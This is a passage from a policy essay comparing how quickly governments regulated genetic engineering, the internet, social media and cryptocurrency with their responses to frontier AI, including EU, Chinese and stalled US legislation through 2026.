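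The city set up a review board, which held open meetings twice a week through the autumn of 1976. Scientists explained their plans to people without scientific training and debated rival safety rules in front of them. The city might have banned the work if the board had failed to produce rules the council could accept. In February 1977 the council unanimously passed an ordinance that went further than the NIH guidelines. It created a local biohazards committee and required regular inspections. Unlike the guidelines, it was a law. It passed three years and eight months after Boyer's announcement. Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and other university towns held similar debates.

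Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979. NIH staff drafted the first, a modest and temporary measure that would mainly have overridden local rules. More ambitious bills soon replaced it, and in 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy proposed giving regulatory authority to a new commission independent of NIH.

None of the bills became law. Many molecular biologists, including some who had supported the pause, lobbied against them because they feared rigid rules and criminal-style penalties for laboratory work. The National Library of Medicine instead attributes the failure to divisions in Congress, where some members wanted strong penalties, some trusted scientists and others preferred to leave the matter to local governments. These explanations are compatible, since lobbying works best on a divided legislature. New evidence also removed much of the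 basis for the fear behind the bills while Congress was still debating them. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ.

### Looser rules, then two systems

At the end of 1978, NIH relaxed its guidelines, especially for work with *E. coli*, and made them easier to change later. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explains that anyone could propose an amendment, which had to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before the advisory committee discussed it in public. The NIH director then decided. The same week that NIH relaxed the guidelines, the committee gained 14 members, including six non-biologists. Fredrickson, the NIH director, had doubted that lay members could follow the science, but later came to think they had calmed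 the politics.

NIH's rules come close to what Collingridge recommended, because the agency could easily correct them as it learned more. If Congress had passed a statute in 1977, the same corrections would have required another vote.

But guidelines for university laboratories were poorly suited to companies that wanted to sell drugs or plant modified crops. In 1986 the Reagan administration responded with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the new products among agencies that already regulated similar ones. The Food and Drug Administration took drugs and food, the Department of Agriculture took plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency took pesticides and certain microbes. The framework rested on the view that a product's risk depends on what it is, not on whether it was made with genetic engineering, so no new statute was necessary. By 1990,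 Fredrickson notes, the Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend the five-agency committee that was supposed to coordinate regulation.

The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, chose the opposite principle and regulated organisms according to the method used to produce them. In 1990 it adopted two directives, one on the use of genetically modified organisms in closed facilities and one on their deliberate release into the environment. A company that wanted to plant a modified crop had to submit a risk assessment and obtain consent, even if a conventionally bred crop with the same trait would have needed neither. Member states had to write the directives into national law, partly so that differing rules would not divide the common market.

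The lag for genetic engineering ranges from twenty months to almost seventeen years, depending on which rules are counted. After Boyer's announcement in June 1973, the interim rules took twenty months and the NIH guidelines took three years, only slightly longer than the EU took after ChatGPT's release to impose duties on developers of general-purpose AI. The European directives on genetic engineering took until 1990.

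### Why it was fast, and why no general US law followed

Very few people had to agree. In 1975 most of the scientists who could do these experiments knew one another, and a large share of them fit into one conference hall. Katja Grace's case study of Asilomar considers the size of the field, commercial involvement, and the risks of lawsuits and legislation as influences on the outcome.

Most of the scientists also depended on the same funder, NIH. Because it already had contracts with nearly everyone concerned, NIH could turn their agreement into enforceable conditions in a day, without a vote in Congress. This is probably the main reason the government responded so quickly. An agreement among 150 scientists would have had much less effect if each had worked for a different private company.

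There was little business to disrupt in 1975, though some money was at stake. Stanford had already applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer technique. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that one of the organisers knew about the application and kept quiet, fearing that the scientists would seem to want any rules that let them end the pause and profit. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, the year of the guidelines. If the pause had come five years later, it would have had to stop firms with investors and products in development.

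The threat of legislation pushed scientists to accept strict rules early, as the lawyers' evening at Asilomar shows. Those rules then made a statute less likely, because opponents of the bills could argue that a law was unnecessary, an argument that grew stronger with each year that passed without an accident. Britain, by contrast, gave oversight to its workplace safety regulator, which had statutory powers over companies as well as universities.

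### What Asilomar left out

The organisers confined the conference to laboratory safety. They did not discuss biological weapons, although the technique could clearly be useful to a weapons programme. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, argues that the organisers deliberately kept military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda because they had to do so to win support for voluntary controls under NIH. The final statement contains little on commercial use beyond a warning that large-scale applications in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems, even though these applications were the part of the field that the NIH guidelines could not properly cover.

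The public was mostly absent too. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) repeats Berg's recollection that the organisers encouraged non-scientists to take part. The lawyer Harold Green recalls in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking* that he was one of only five non-scientists they invited as participants. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, but the conference never formally discussed it.

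Vermeer nevertheless presents Asilomar as a widely accepted example of successful governance under uncertainty. Scientists kept to the pause, agreed on rules and resumed their work safely. However, the safety record is weaker evidence that the rules worked than it looks, because if the organisms were never very dangerous, laboratories might have avoided disaster under much looser rules. The record also doesn't show how well the system would have coped with a serious hazard.

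Several scholars doubt that anyone should copy Asilomar. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* warns against relying on "Asilomar-in-memory", a myth in which scientists alone foresaw a danger and dealt with it. An essay in *Science*, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, argues that such self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually breeds distrust. Self-regulation also depends on the scientific community staying small. After scientists learned to edit genes much more precisely, many called for a halt to creating babies with edited genes. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced that he had created such babies anyway, and some colleagues had known of his plan but had not stopped it.

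Aidinoff and Kaiser argue that scientists' self-policing was only a small part of why the American system worked, and that public debate in places like Cambridge accounted for much of the rest. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, which they credit partly to the clear rules and public trust that came out of the hearings. It's hard to say how much the ordinance contributed, because Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies anyway. But it clearly did not drive the industry away, though many scientists had feared local regulation would.

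## How governments responded to the internet, social media and cryptocurrency

Governments left social media alone for years, but they acted sooner on the internet and, in part, on cryptocurrency. The US Congress legislated on the internet within three years, mostly to the benefit of internet companies. Governments applied their money-laundering laws to cryptocurrency fairly soon but took well over a decade to write rules for its markets. All three are nevertheless the usual examples of technologies that governments left alone for too long. TechRadar's *Everyone is wrong about AI regulation*, an opinion column, gives a typical account, in which the early web was "the wild west" and officials left it alone for years.

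The table counts each law from the day its duties began, with the time since the technology's start in brackets.

| | The web | Social media | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 1993: CERN puts the web in the public domain | February 2004: Facebook launches | January 2009: Bitcoin starts running |
| First official recognition | September 1993: US plan for a national information infrastructure (5 months) | February 2009: child-safety pledge to the European Commission (5 years) | October 2012: European Central Bank report (3 years 9 months) |
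| First binding rule | February 1996: US Communications Decency Act (2 years 9 months) | January 2018: Germany's network law, after a narrower Australian law in 2015 (13 years 11 months) | March 2013: US Treasury guidance on money laundering (4 years 2 months) |
| First comprehensive law | January 2002: EU e-commerce directive (8 years 8 months) | August 2023: EU Digital Services Act (19 years 6 months) | December 2024: EU regulation on crypto-assets (almost 16 years) |

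### The internet

Vermeer traces the internet's development back more than seven decades, but for most of that time few people outside universities and laboratories could have noticed it. The World Wide Web, a system of linked pages from CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, made it visible. In January 1993 a centre at the University of Illinois began giving out early versions of Mosaic, a browser that ordinary people could use. On 30 April CERN put the web into the public domain, so anyone could build on it without paying. But the web spread slowly compared with ChatGPT. By late 1993 there were just over 500 known web servers, and the web made up 1 percent of internet traffic, according to CERN's *The birth of the World Wide Web*.

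In September of that year, the Clinton administration published the US government's first official plan, *The National Information Infrastructure*, and promised to help connect the country's networks, computers and databases. The plan covered much more than the web, so it is about as loose a case of recognition as the EU's 2021 draft of the AI Act. But the administration already took the view that would guide policy for the rest of the decade, that private firms were building the network and the government's job was to encourage their investment and change any regulations that got in the way.

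Adam Thierer, a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, traces this attitude to the late 1960s, when the Federal Communications Commission began to separate "basic" telephone service, which it regulated tightly, from "enhanced" computer services, which it considered outside its authority. American officials therefore already had a policy of restraint when the web arrived.

Congress departed from it almost at once. The Communications Decency Act, part of a large telecommunications law, made it a crime to knowingly send "indecent" or "patently offensive" material to minors, with up to two years in prison for each violation. According to Media Coalition, President Bill Clinton signed it on 8 February 1996. That was 33 months after CERN's announcement, about as long as the EU took to impose duties on model developers after ChatGPT's release.

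The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules on 26 June 1997, in an opinion excerpted in Teaching American History's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*. The Court found that Congress had defined neither "indecent" nor "patently offensive", so people could not tell whether a serious discussion of birth control or prison rape was a crime. Most websites had no affordable way to check a visitor's age, so they could comply only by keeping the material from adults as well. The justices also refused to treat the internet like broadcasting, where they had allowed stricter rules because frequencies were scarce and programmes came into people's homes uninvited. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the decision gave online speech the same strong protection as print. Every later American proposal on social media has had to take that protection into account.

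#### Section 230

Section 230, which the lawsuit did not challenge, survived and turned out to be the most important part of the act. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) recounts the two court cases that led Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden to write it. In 1991 a federal court compared CompuServe, an online service that did not edit its forums, to a newsstand, and held that it could be liable for a defamatory post only if it knew of the post or had reason to. In 1995 a New York court compared CompuServe's rival Prodigy to a newspaper, and held it responsible for everything on its message boards because it used software and staff to remove offensive messages. After the Prodigy ruling, which Cox called "backward", an online service could lower its legal risk by not moderating at all.

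Section 230 solved this problem with two protections. The law does not treat a website as the "publisher or speaker" of something another person posts, and the website is not liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. These protections do not cover federal crimes, copyright claims or content the website helped to create. Cox (2020) describes the basic principle as holding whoever creates the illegal content liable.

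Courts soon interpreted the protection Congress had given websites very broadly. In 1995 an unknown user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received threats and complained to AOL, which removed the advertisement, but a similar one appeared. His lawyers argued that AOL, like a newsstand, had a duty to act once it knew about the advertisements. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1997, and other appeals courts largely followed it. Websites now had more protection than CompuServe had before Congress intervened.

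#### "The private sector should lead"

On 1 July 1997, five days after the Supreme Court's decision, Clinton told federal agencies to follow a new set of principles for online commerce. The order is in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), and the principles themselves are in the White House's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. The heading of the first was "The private sector should lead". Governments were to avoid new taxes and unnecessary regulations, and to intervene mainly to protect competition, property and privacy and to prevent fraud. The administration thought that sixty years of telephone and broadcasting law might not fit the internet and wanted to revise or repeal whatever held it back. It also preferred watching experiments with electronic payments case by case to regulating them. (It was much less relaxed about strong encryption, whose export it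 restricted for security reasons.)

The framework relied on companies to protect privacy voluntarily, but the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, soon found that many did not. Of the 212 commercial children's websites it surveyed in March 1998, 89 percent collected personal information from children, 24 percent posted a privacy policy, and 1 percent required a parent's consent. Seven months later, on 21 October, Clinton signed a children's privacy law that had broad support from industry. From 21 April 2000, the FTC required certain commercial websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13.

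This was the first of the American laws described here to place a lasting direct duty on websites, and it took effect almost seven years after the web's start. But Congress acted quickly once it had the survey. The problem was easy to count, the victims were children, and the law required little of companies that did not serve them. Few later complaints about social media had all three advantages.

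The other important law of that October, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, was a bargain between copyright owners, who feared mass copying, and internet companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) Safe Harbor Provisions for Online Service Providers* (2020) explains that internet companies feared liability for such copying would damage their business and stifle innovation. Congress protected an online service from claims over its users' copying if the service promptly removed the material after a valid complaint and met other conditions.

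The EU extended this model to all illegal content. Under its e-commerce directive of 2000, a company that hosts other people's material is not liable if it does not know the material is illegal and removes it promptly after finding out. Member states may not order such companies to monitor everything their users post. The directive also required online traders to identify themselves and label advertising, and it let a company operate across the EU mainly under the rules of its home state. Member states had until January 2002 to write the directive into national law.

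Both the United States and Europe had set rules for the internet within nine years of the web's opening. The rules mainly specified what companies would not be liable for, and they proved hard to change. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Study*, published in 2020, was the first government study of whether the copyright takedown system worked. By then online services were receiving over a million complaints a day. The office found the system "unbalanced" but recommended no wholesale changes. By 2024 Congress had amended Section 230 only twice, in 1998 to make services tell customers about parental controls and in 2018 to allow certain cases over sex trafficking and prostitution.

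### Social media

Thierer writes that search engines, social media and smartphones were "born free" as a result of these decisions. Facebook is the usual starting point for social media, although it had predecessors. It opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. Measuring from the later date would shorten every lag by more than two and a half years but would not change the overall comparison much.

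Governments first responded to social media with voluntary pledges and existing legal powers. In February 2009 the European Commission persuaded the main social networks, including Facebook and MySpace, to sign voluntary principles on children's safety. In November 2011 Facebook settled an FTC complaint that it had deceived users about their privacy, and agreed to independent privacy audits for twenty years. The FTC used its general power over deceptive business practices, much as Italy's regulator later used privacy law against ChatGPT, but the settlement came almost eight years after Facebook's launch.

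#### The first laws

Australia passed a narrow law in 2015 that let a new commissioner order large social networks to remove posts bullying a child. Germany went much further in 2017 with its Network Enforcement Act, which applied to social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. They had to remove obviously illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within a week, or face fines of up to €50 million. Companies had until January 2018 to get their procedures ready.

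Two conditions made it easier for Germany to act. Its criminal code already banned incitement to hatred and Holocaust denial, so legislators only had to decide how fast companies had to react to illegal posts. They also had evidence that voluntary measures had failed. The companies had promised in 2015 to review most complaints within a day, but tests for the government in early 2017 found that Facebook and Twitter still left up most of the illegal posts users reported. The FTC's survey had made the American children's law easier to pass in the same way.

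Broader laws followed in the 2020s:

- The EU's Digital Services Act became law in 2022. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have had to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society since August 2023, and to pay for independent audits. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The act keeps the liability shield of 2000 and adds duties alongside it.
- The UK's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, four and a half years after the government first set out its plans. Platforms must assess the risk that users will meet illegal content and take steps to reduce it, and must protect children from some legal content as well. The main duties began in March and July 2025.
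- Australia's age limit took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars.

The Australian parliament passed the social media age limit about a week after the government introduced the bill, more than twenty years after Facebook's launch. Slow legislative procedure therefore cannot explain much of the delay. For most of those years, legislators either did not want a law on social media or could not agree on one.

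The United States still has no general law on social media. Congress has passed laws on particular problems, such as the publication of intimate images without consent. States have passed many laws, but courts have blocked several of them. In July 2024 the Senate passed a broad bill on children's online safety by 91 votes to 3, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

#### What delayed action

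Constitutional law explains much of the difference between the United States and Europe. A federal rule on what platforms must take down would face the same First Amendment test as the 1996 indecency rules. Repealing Section 230 would not remove that obstacle. The Congressional Research Service notes that the First Amendment might protect some decisions to host or remove posts, though probably fewer than Section 230 does. In 2024 the Supreme Court partly confirmed this, reasoning in a dispute over Texas and Florida laws that a platform's choices about which posts to show are a form of expression.

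Europe has no First Amendment, but its general law still took nearly two decades. This was partly because the directive of 2000 limited member states' power to make rules for platforms based elsewhere in the EU, and most big American platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. Austria copied much of Germany's law, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a member state could not impose such general obligations on platforms based in another. Effective rules had to come from the EU as a whole, which meant reopening an arrangement that companies across the continent relied on.

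Section 230's liability shield also kept evidence hidden. Governments often learn from lawsuits how a product affects people, because plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents. Section 230 lets a company end many cases before plaintiffs can get those documents. A 2010 study of federal rulings on the section, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that almost all of them came before trial. Much of what the public knows about Facebook's own research came instead from Frances Haugen, a former employee who leaked internal documents in 2021, including some about the effects of Instagram, which Facebook owned, on teenage girls.

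The harm from social media was harder to establish than the harm from a defective car, which injures identifiable people. Social media may make many people slightly more anxious, misinformed or hostile, but researchers still disagree about how much of this it causes. Politicians also disagreed about whether companies removed too much content or too little. Some of the bills to amend Section 230 aimed to make them remove more, and others less. Even if most members of Congress were unhappy with the law, there might be no majority for any particular change.

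Social media was also probably harder to regulate because people liked it and used it every day. In 2024, when TikTok had about 170 million American users, Congress passed a law requiring its Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The app went dark for a few hours in January 2025, and President Donald Trump, who had built a large following on it, postponed enforcement on his first day back in office. If so many voters can delay a law that Congress passed on national security grounds, they can probably discourage weaker proposals from getting that far. This is the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma, except that users resisted as well as the company.

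### Cryptocurrency

Bitcoin, the first successful cryptocurrency, is digital money without a bank or any other issuer. Its users' computers together keep a public record of every payment. The network started in January 2009, but hardly anyone outside a small circle of programmers used it for about two years. Counting from 2011, when journalists began to report on an online drug market that took payment in bitcoin, the first binding rule came in about two years.

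The European Central Bank published a report on virtual currencies in October 2012. In March 2013 the US Treasury's financial crimes office, FinCEN, issued guidance that applied the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 to businesses that exchanged virtual currency for customers. These businesses counted as money transmitters, so they had to register, keep records and report suspicious transactions. People who only used bitcoin to buy things were exempt from these requirements. The guidance created no new law, but it made clear that exchanges already had enforceable duties under the Act.

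In December 2013, days after bitcoin's price first passed 1,000 dollars, China's central bank and four other agencies banned banks and payment companies from dealing in bitcoin. Individuals could still trade it at their own risk. The government closed the country's exchanges in 2017 and declared all cryptocurrency business illegal in 2021.

New York introduced the first detailed American licence for cryptocurrency businesses in 2015. Companies that stored or exchanged virtual currency for New Yorkers had to hold enough capital, protect customers' assets, guard against hackers and check for money laundering. Several exchanges left the state rather than apply. Their departure gave other states a reason to hesitate before adopting similar rules, since companies can relocate much more easily than university laboratories can.

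#### From crime to markets

Rules for the market itself took far longer. The EU adopted its regulation on crypto-assets in 2023. Anyone who offers a new token to the public must publish a document describing it and its risks, and exchanges need a licence. Issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value such as one dollar, must hold reserves. The stablecoin rules took effect in June 2024 and the rest that December. The United States passed its own stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. It requires issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for every dollar of coins and takes effect no later than January 2027, eighteen years after Bitcoin started.

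Money-laundering rules came first because governments had little left to decide. Existing law defined money transmitters by what they did, which was to move value from one person to another, so FinCEN could apply it to bitcoin businesses without asking Congress. Nobody in government argued that drug dealers should be able to make anonymous payments. Officials could also enforce the rules through exchanges, because most people who want to turn coins into dollars need a company with a bank account, even though the Bitcoin network itself has no owner to give orders to. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets money-laundering standards and publicly lists countries that fall short, extended those standards to cryptocurrency businesses in 2018 and 2019.

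Market rules were much harder to apply because regulators first had to decide what a cryptocurrency is. If a token is a security, like a share in a company, its seller must register it and disclose a great deal about the business behind it, but most of those duties disappear if it is a commodity, like wheat. In the United States, the classification also determines whether the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is in charge. Both agencies claimed parts of the field and brought cases one at a time, which is roughly what the White House had recommended for electronic payments in 1997. Officials also had a reason to hold back, because a licence could make a speculative product look safe.

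Two events made delay harder to defend. In 2019 Facebook announced a stablecoin, Libra, which could have reached more than two billion people at once. European finance ministers objected strongly, and the European Commission proposed its cryptocurrency regulation the next year. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, the exchange FTX collapsed and left customers short of billions of dollars. By then, EU negotiators had agreed on the main text of their regulation. Congress had no comparable bill close to passage, and FTX's failure did not quickly lead to one.

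As of late 2026, the United States still lacks a law for the wider cryptocurrency market. The House passed a bill to create one, the Clarity Act, in 2025. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) explains that the bill would divide oversight between the SEC and the CFTC, with the larger share going to the CFTC. Critics see this as the industry's way of choosing the weaker regulator, which the industry denies. For now, the rules depend heavily on who is president. The SEC pursued cryptocurrency companies aggressively under Biden and changed course under Trump, who appointed a former industry adviser to lead the agency.

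A later administration could not simply reverse a statute, which gives the industry a strong reason to want one and opponents a reason to block one they consider lax. On 15 September 2026, a Senate vote on whether to take up the CLARITY Act failed, with 49 in favour and 50 against, when 60 votes were needed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that all the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it. EconoTimes' *Lummis Frames CLARITY Act Dispute Around Crypto Contract Terms* (2026) notes that senators had not voted on the bill's final passage. In mid-November, Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, was still weighing its chances for the rest of the session. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again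 in both chambers.

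## The view that governments have not moved faster on AI

Sceptics can accept every date given so far and still deny that governments moved unusually fast on AI. They can date AI's emergence earlier, discount non-binding measures, or point out that AI develops faster than earlier technologies did.

### The starting date

The EU's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Cohen, Boyer and their colleagues published their paper on the first recombinant plasmids in November 1973, and NIH issued its guidelines 31 months later, in June 1976. By this count the US government of the 1970s was about as quick as the EU of the 2020s. The match is less exact if the lag is counted from Boyer's announcement in June 1973, which makes it 36 months.

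AI's lag varies far more with the starting date. It could be measured from September 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which led much of the field to adopt its approach. It could also be measured from May 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3, the forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. The EU's duties came 12 years and 10 months after AlexNet's win, and 5 years and 2 months after GPT-3.

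The table gives the lags in years for all five technologies. For AI, the first binding rules are China's Interim Measures (August 2023), and the general European rules are the AI Act's duties on models (August 2025). For genetic engineering, they are the NIH guidelines (June 1976) and the genetic engineering directives (October 1991, when national laws were due). For the internet, they are the US Communications Decency Act (February 1996) and the e-commerce directive (January 2002). For social media, they are Germany's network law (January 2018) and the Digital Services Act (August 2023). For cryptocurrency, they are the US Treasury's guidance on bitcoin businesses (March 2013) and the crypto-assets regulation (December 2024).

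| Technology | Start of the clock | Years to first binding rule | Years to general European rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | AlexNet, September 2012 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| | GPT-3, May 2020 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| | 100 million users, January 2023 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Genetic engineering | First joined DNA from Berg's laboratory, October 1972 | 3.7 | 19.0 |
| | Boyer's announcement, June 1973 | 3.0 | 18.4 |
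| | Paper on plasmids, November 1973 | 2.6 | 17.9 |
| The internet | First link of the ARPANET, its forerunner, October 1969 | 26.3 | 32.2 |
| | Web in the public domain, April 1993 | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| Social media | Facebook's launch, February 2004 | 13.9 | 19.6 |
| | 100 million users, August 2008 | 9.4 | 15.0 |
| Cryptocurrency | Bitcoin's launch, January 2009 | 4.2 | 16.0 |
| | First wide press coverage, mid-2011 | 1.8 | 13.6 |

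AI has the shortest lag to general European rules even when every technology is counted from its earliest date in the table. Counting AI from 2012 makes it look slow only if the other technologies' start dates stay the same. TechRadar dates the internet from the late 1980s, which adds about five years to the web's lag, and counting from the ARPANET adds more than twenty.

That column is the fairer test because it compares European lawmakers with their own record. The column for first binding rules uses whichever government acted first, which was China for AI, Germany for social media and the United States for the other three. It also mixes new rules with old ones, since the Treasury's guidance applied a 1970 law to bitcoin. If old laws count, AI's lag falls to the four months Italy took to act against ChatGPT.

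The sceptics have a better case in the United States. Congress passed an internet law 2.8 years after the web opened, and NIH issued its guidelines within three years of Boyer's announcement. Four years after ChatGPT's release, no federal statute imposes general safety duties on frontier developers. Biden's reporting requirements came much sooner but lasted only about a year.

Sceptics can also argue that quick regulation is normal and that the internet was the exception. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes a cycle, repeated from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate. AEI's *How tech regulatory approaches have changed and not for the better* describes the hands-off American policy of 1997 as a bipartisan understanding that later experience with social media destroyed. If both are right, the restraint of the 1990s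 needs explaining at least as much as the activity of 2023.

Dickinson, however, argues against new technology laws and chooses examples of overreaction to support that argument. The cycle also allows any length of time between the fear and the law, so we can't use it to judge whether AI's lag was short.

Governments can also regulate a technology without passing a general law. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) notes that early rules for both biotechnology and the internet were targeted rather than blanket. Laboratories in several countries already worked under rules for many of the 17.9 years between the paper on plasmids and the European directives.

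### Pledges and pending bills

Most of the AI provisions that Schwab and colleagues counted have no legal force, and neither does the White House accord of September 2026. Members of the US Congress have passed very few AI bills despite proposing many. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 in the 2023–24 Congress alone.

The most developed American proposal of 2026 was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than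 50 people or doing over $1 billion of property damage. The framework would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn the existing floor into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call. Congress could therefore pass its first general law on frontier AI and leave some developers with fewer duties than before, even though the law would count as progress in a tally of binding rules.

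On 23 July members of the House introduced two narrower bills. The FRONTIER Act moved the audits and transparency reports from the larger draft into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, could order a company to do so if its system could cause catastrophic harm.

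House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The Senate was no further along. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported no timetable for a vote on any of three Senate proposals: John Kennedy's on shutdown, Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill.

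Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the chance to act before the November elections "essentially shut". Some House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that by late September the only plausible measure left was a weak one on the electricity costs of AI. On 30 November, Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, still listed the Lieu–Moran bill among proposals. The AI bills, like the Clarity Act on cryptocurrency, will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027.

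Congress often fails to pass bills on new technologies. It passed none of the recombinant DNA bills of the 1970s and no general law on social media, so the stalled AI bills do not show that it has become slower. In the 1970s, however, NIH could enforce its own rules through research grants, whereas no federal agency has similar leverage over the companies that train frontier models.

The EU's AI Act is in force, but the EU has few people to enforce it. The European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 staff, and the Commission appointed its 60-member scientific panel on frontier models only in June 2026, ten months after the rules for those models began to apply. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, so it was unclear whether it covered a security breach in summer 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

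In an assessment published on 27 September 2026, The New York Times concluded that AI had opened one of the widest gaps ever between technology and policymaking. Drawing on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts, it reported that laws from two years earlier were having little effect and that participants in international summits soon forgot what they had agreed. Dozens of American AI safety proposals were on hold, and the chairman of the House committee responsible for many of them expected no vote until 2027. Parekh (2026) summarises the assessment in *AI*.

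The interviews are good evidence that officials feel overwhelmed, but weaker evidence about history. Few of the people who deal with AI today could compare it from experience with genetic engineering in 1975 or the web in 1995. Governments could also act sooner than they ever had before and still fall further behind if the technology advanced even faster.

American enforcement capacity is even smaller. Kornbluh puts the annual budget of the federal AI testing centre at about $10 million, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends on overseeing drugs. Kornbluh wants much stronger regulation, and the FDA is a demanding comparison for a three-year-old centre because it has supervised a whole industry for decades. Even so, the centre can examine only a few models closely on that budget.

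### A faster technology

A United Nations panel concluded in July 2026 that policymakers were struggling to keep up with AI (Moon, 2026, *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*). *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) links the same complaint to the pacing problem: companies released generative AI faster than governments could make policy, and many risks became apparent only once the systems were in wide use.

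Dividing each response lag by the time the technology took to reach 100 million users makes this argument more exact. ChatGPT took two months and Facebook about 54. The EU's 32-month lag on AI was 16 times ChatGPT's figure, and China's lag of eight and a half months was about 4 times that figure. Germany's social media law came after 3 times Facebook's figure, and the Digital Services Act after a little over 4 times. By this measure, the EU took nearly four times as long to respond to AI as to social media, and even China was no faster on AI than the EU had been on Facebook.

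This is probably the sceptics' best argument, but it depends heavily on how quickly ChatGPT reached 100 million users. It spread so fast partly because billions of people already had phones and internet connections, and the number of users is a poor measure of how much harm a product does. Counting model generations instead gives a less extreme result. If developers train a frontier model once or twice a year, the EU's 32 months cover about three to five generations. GPT-5 appeared five days after the EU's duties began, but those duties apply to later models without a new vote, so legislators do not have to start again with each generation.

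#### Measuring lags across countries

An informal analysis published online in 2026 measured response lags with the three dates described earlier, T0, T1 and T2. It covered six milestones in language models, self-driving cars and protein structure prediction, and tracked the first official recognition and first binding rule for each in China, the EU, the UK and the United States up to the end of 2025. Governments often recognised a capability quickly, and most of the delay came between recognition and a binding rule. China was the fastest on every milestone for which any of the four had a binding rule. The analysis gives no median for the United States or the UK because most of their cases were still open.

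The analysis gives China's median lag as 10.2 months in one place and 31 months in another, where it merges related milestones. The merging probably explains the difference, since China's Interim Measures covered both ChatGPT and GPT-4, and treating the two models as separate cases counts one fast rule twice. The range for the EU, 32 to 62 months, mostly reflects which model is used as the starting point. The lower figure matches the time from ChatGPT to a day in August 2025, and the higher figure matches the time from GPT-3 to the same day.

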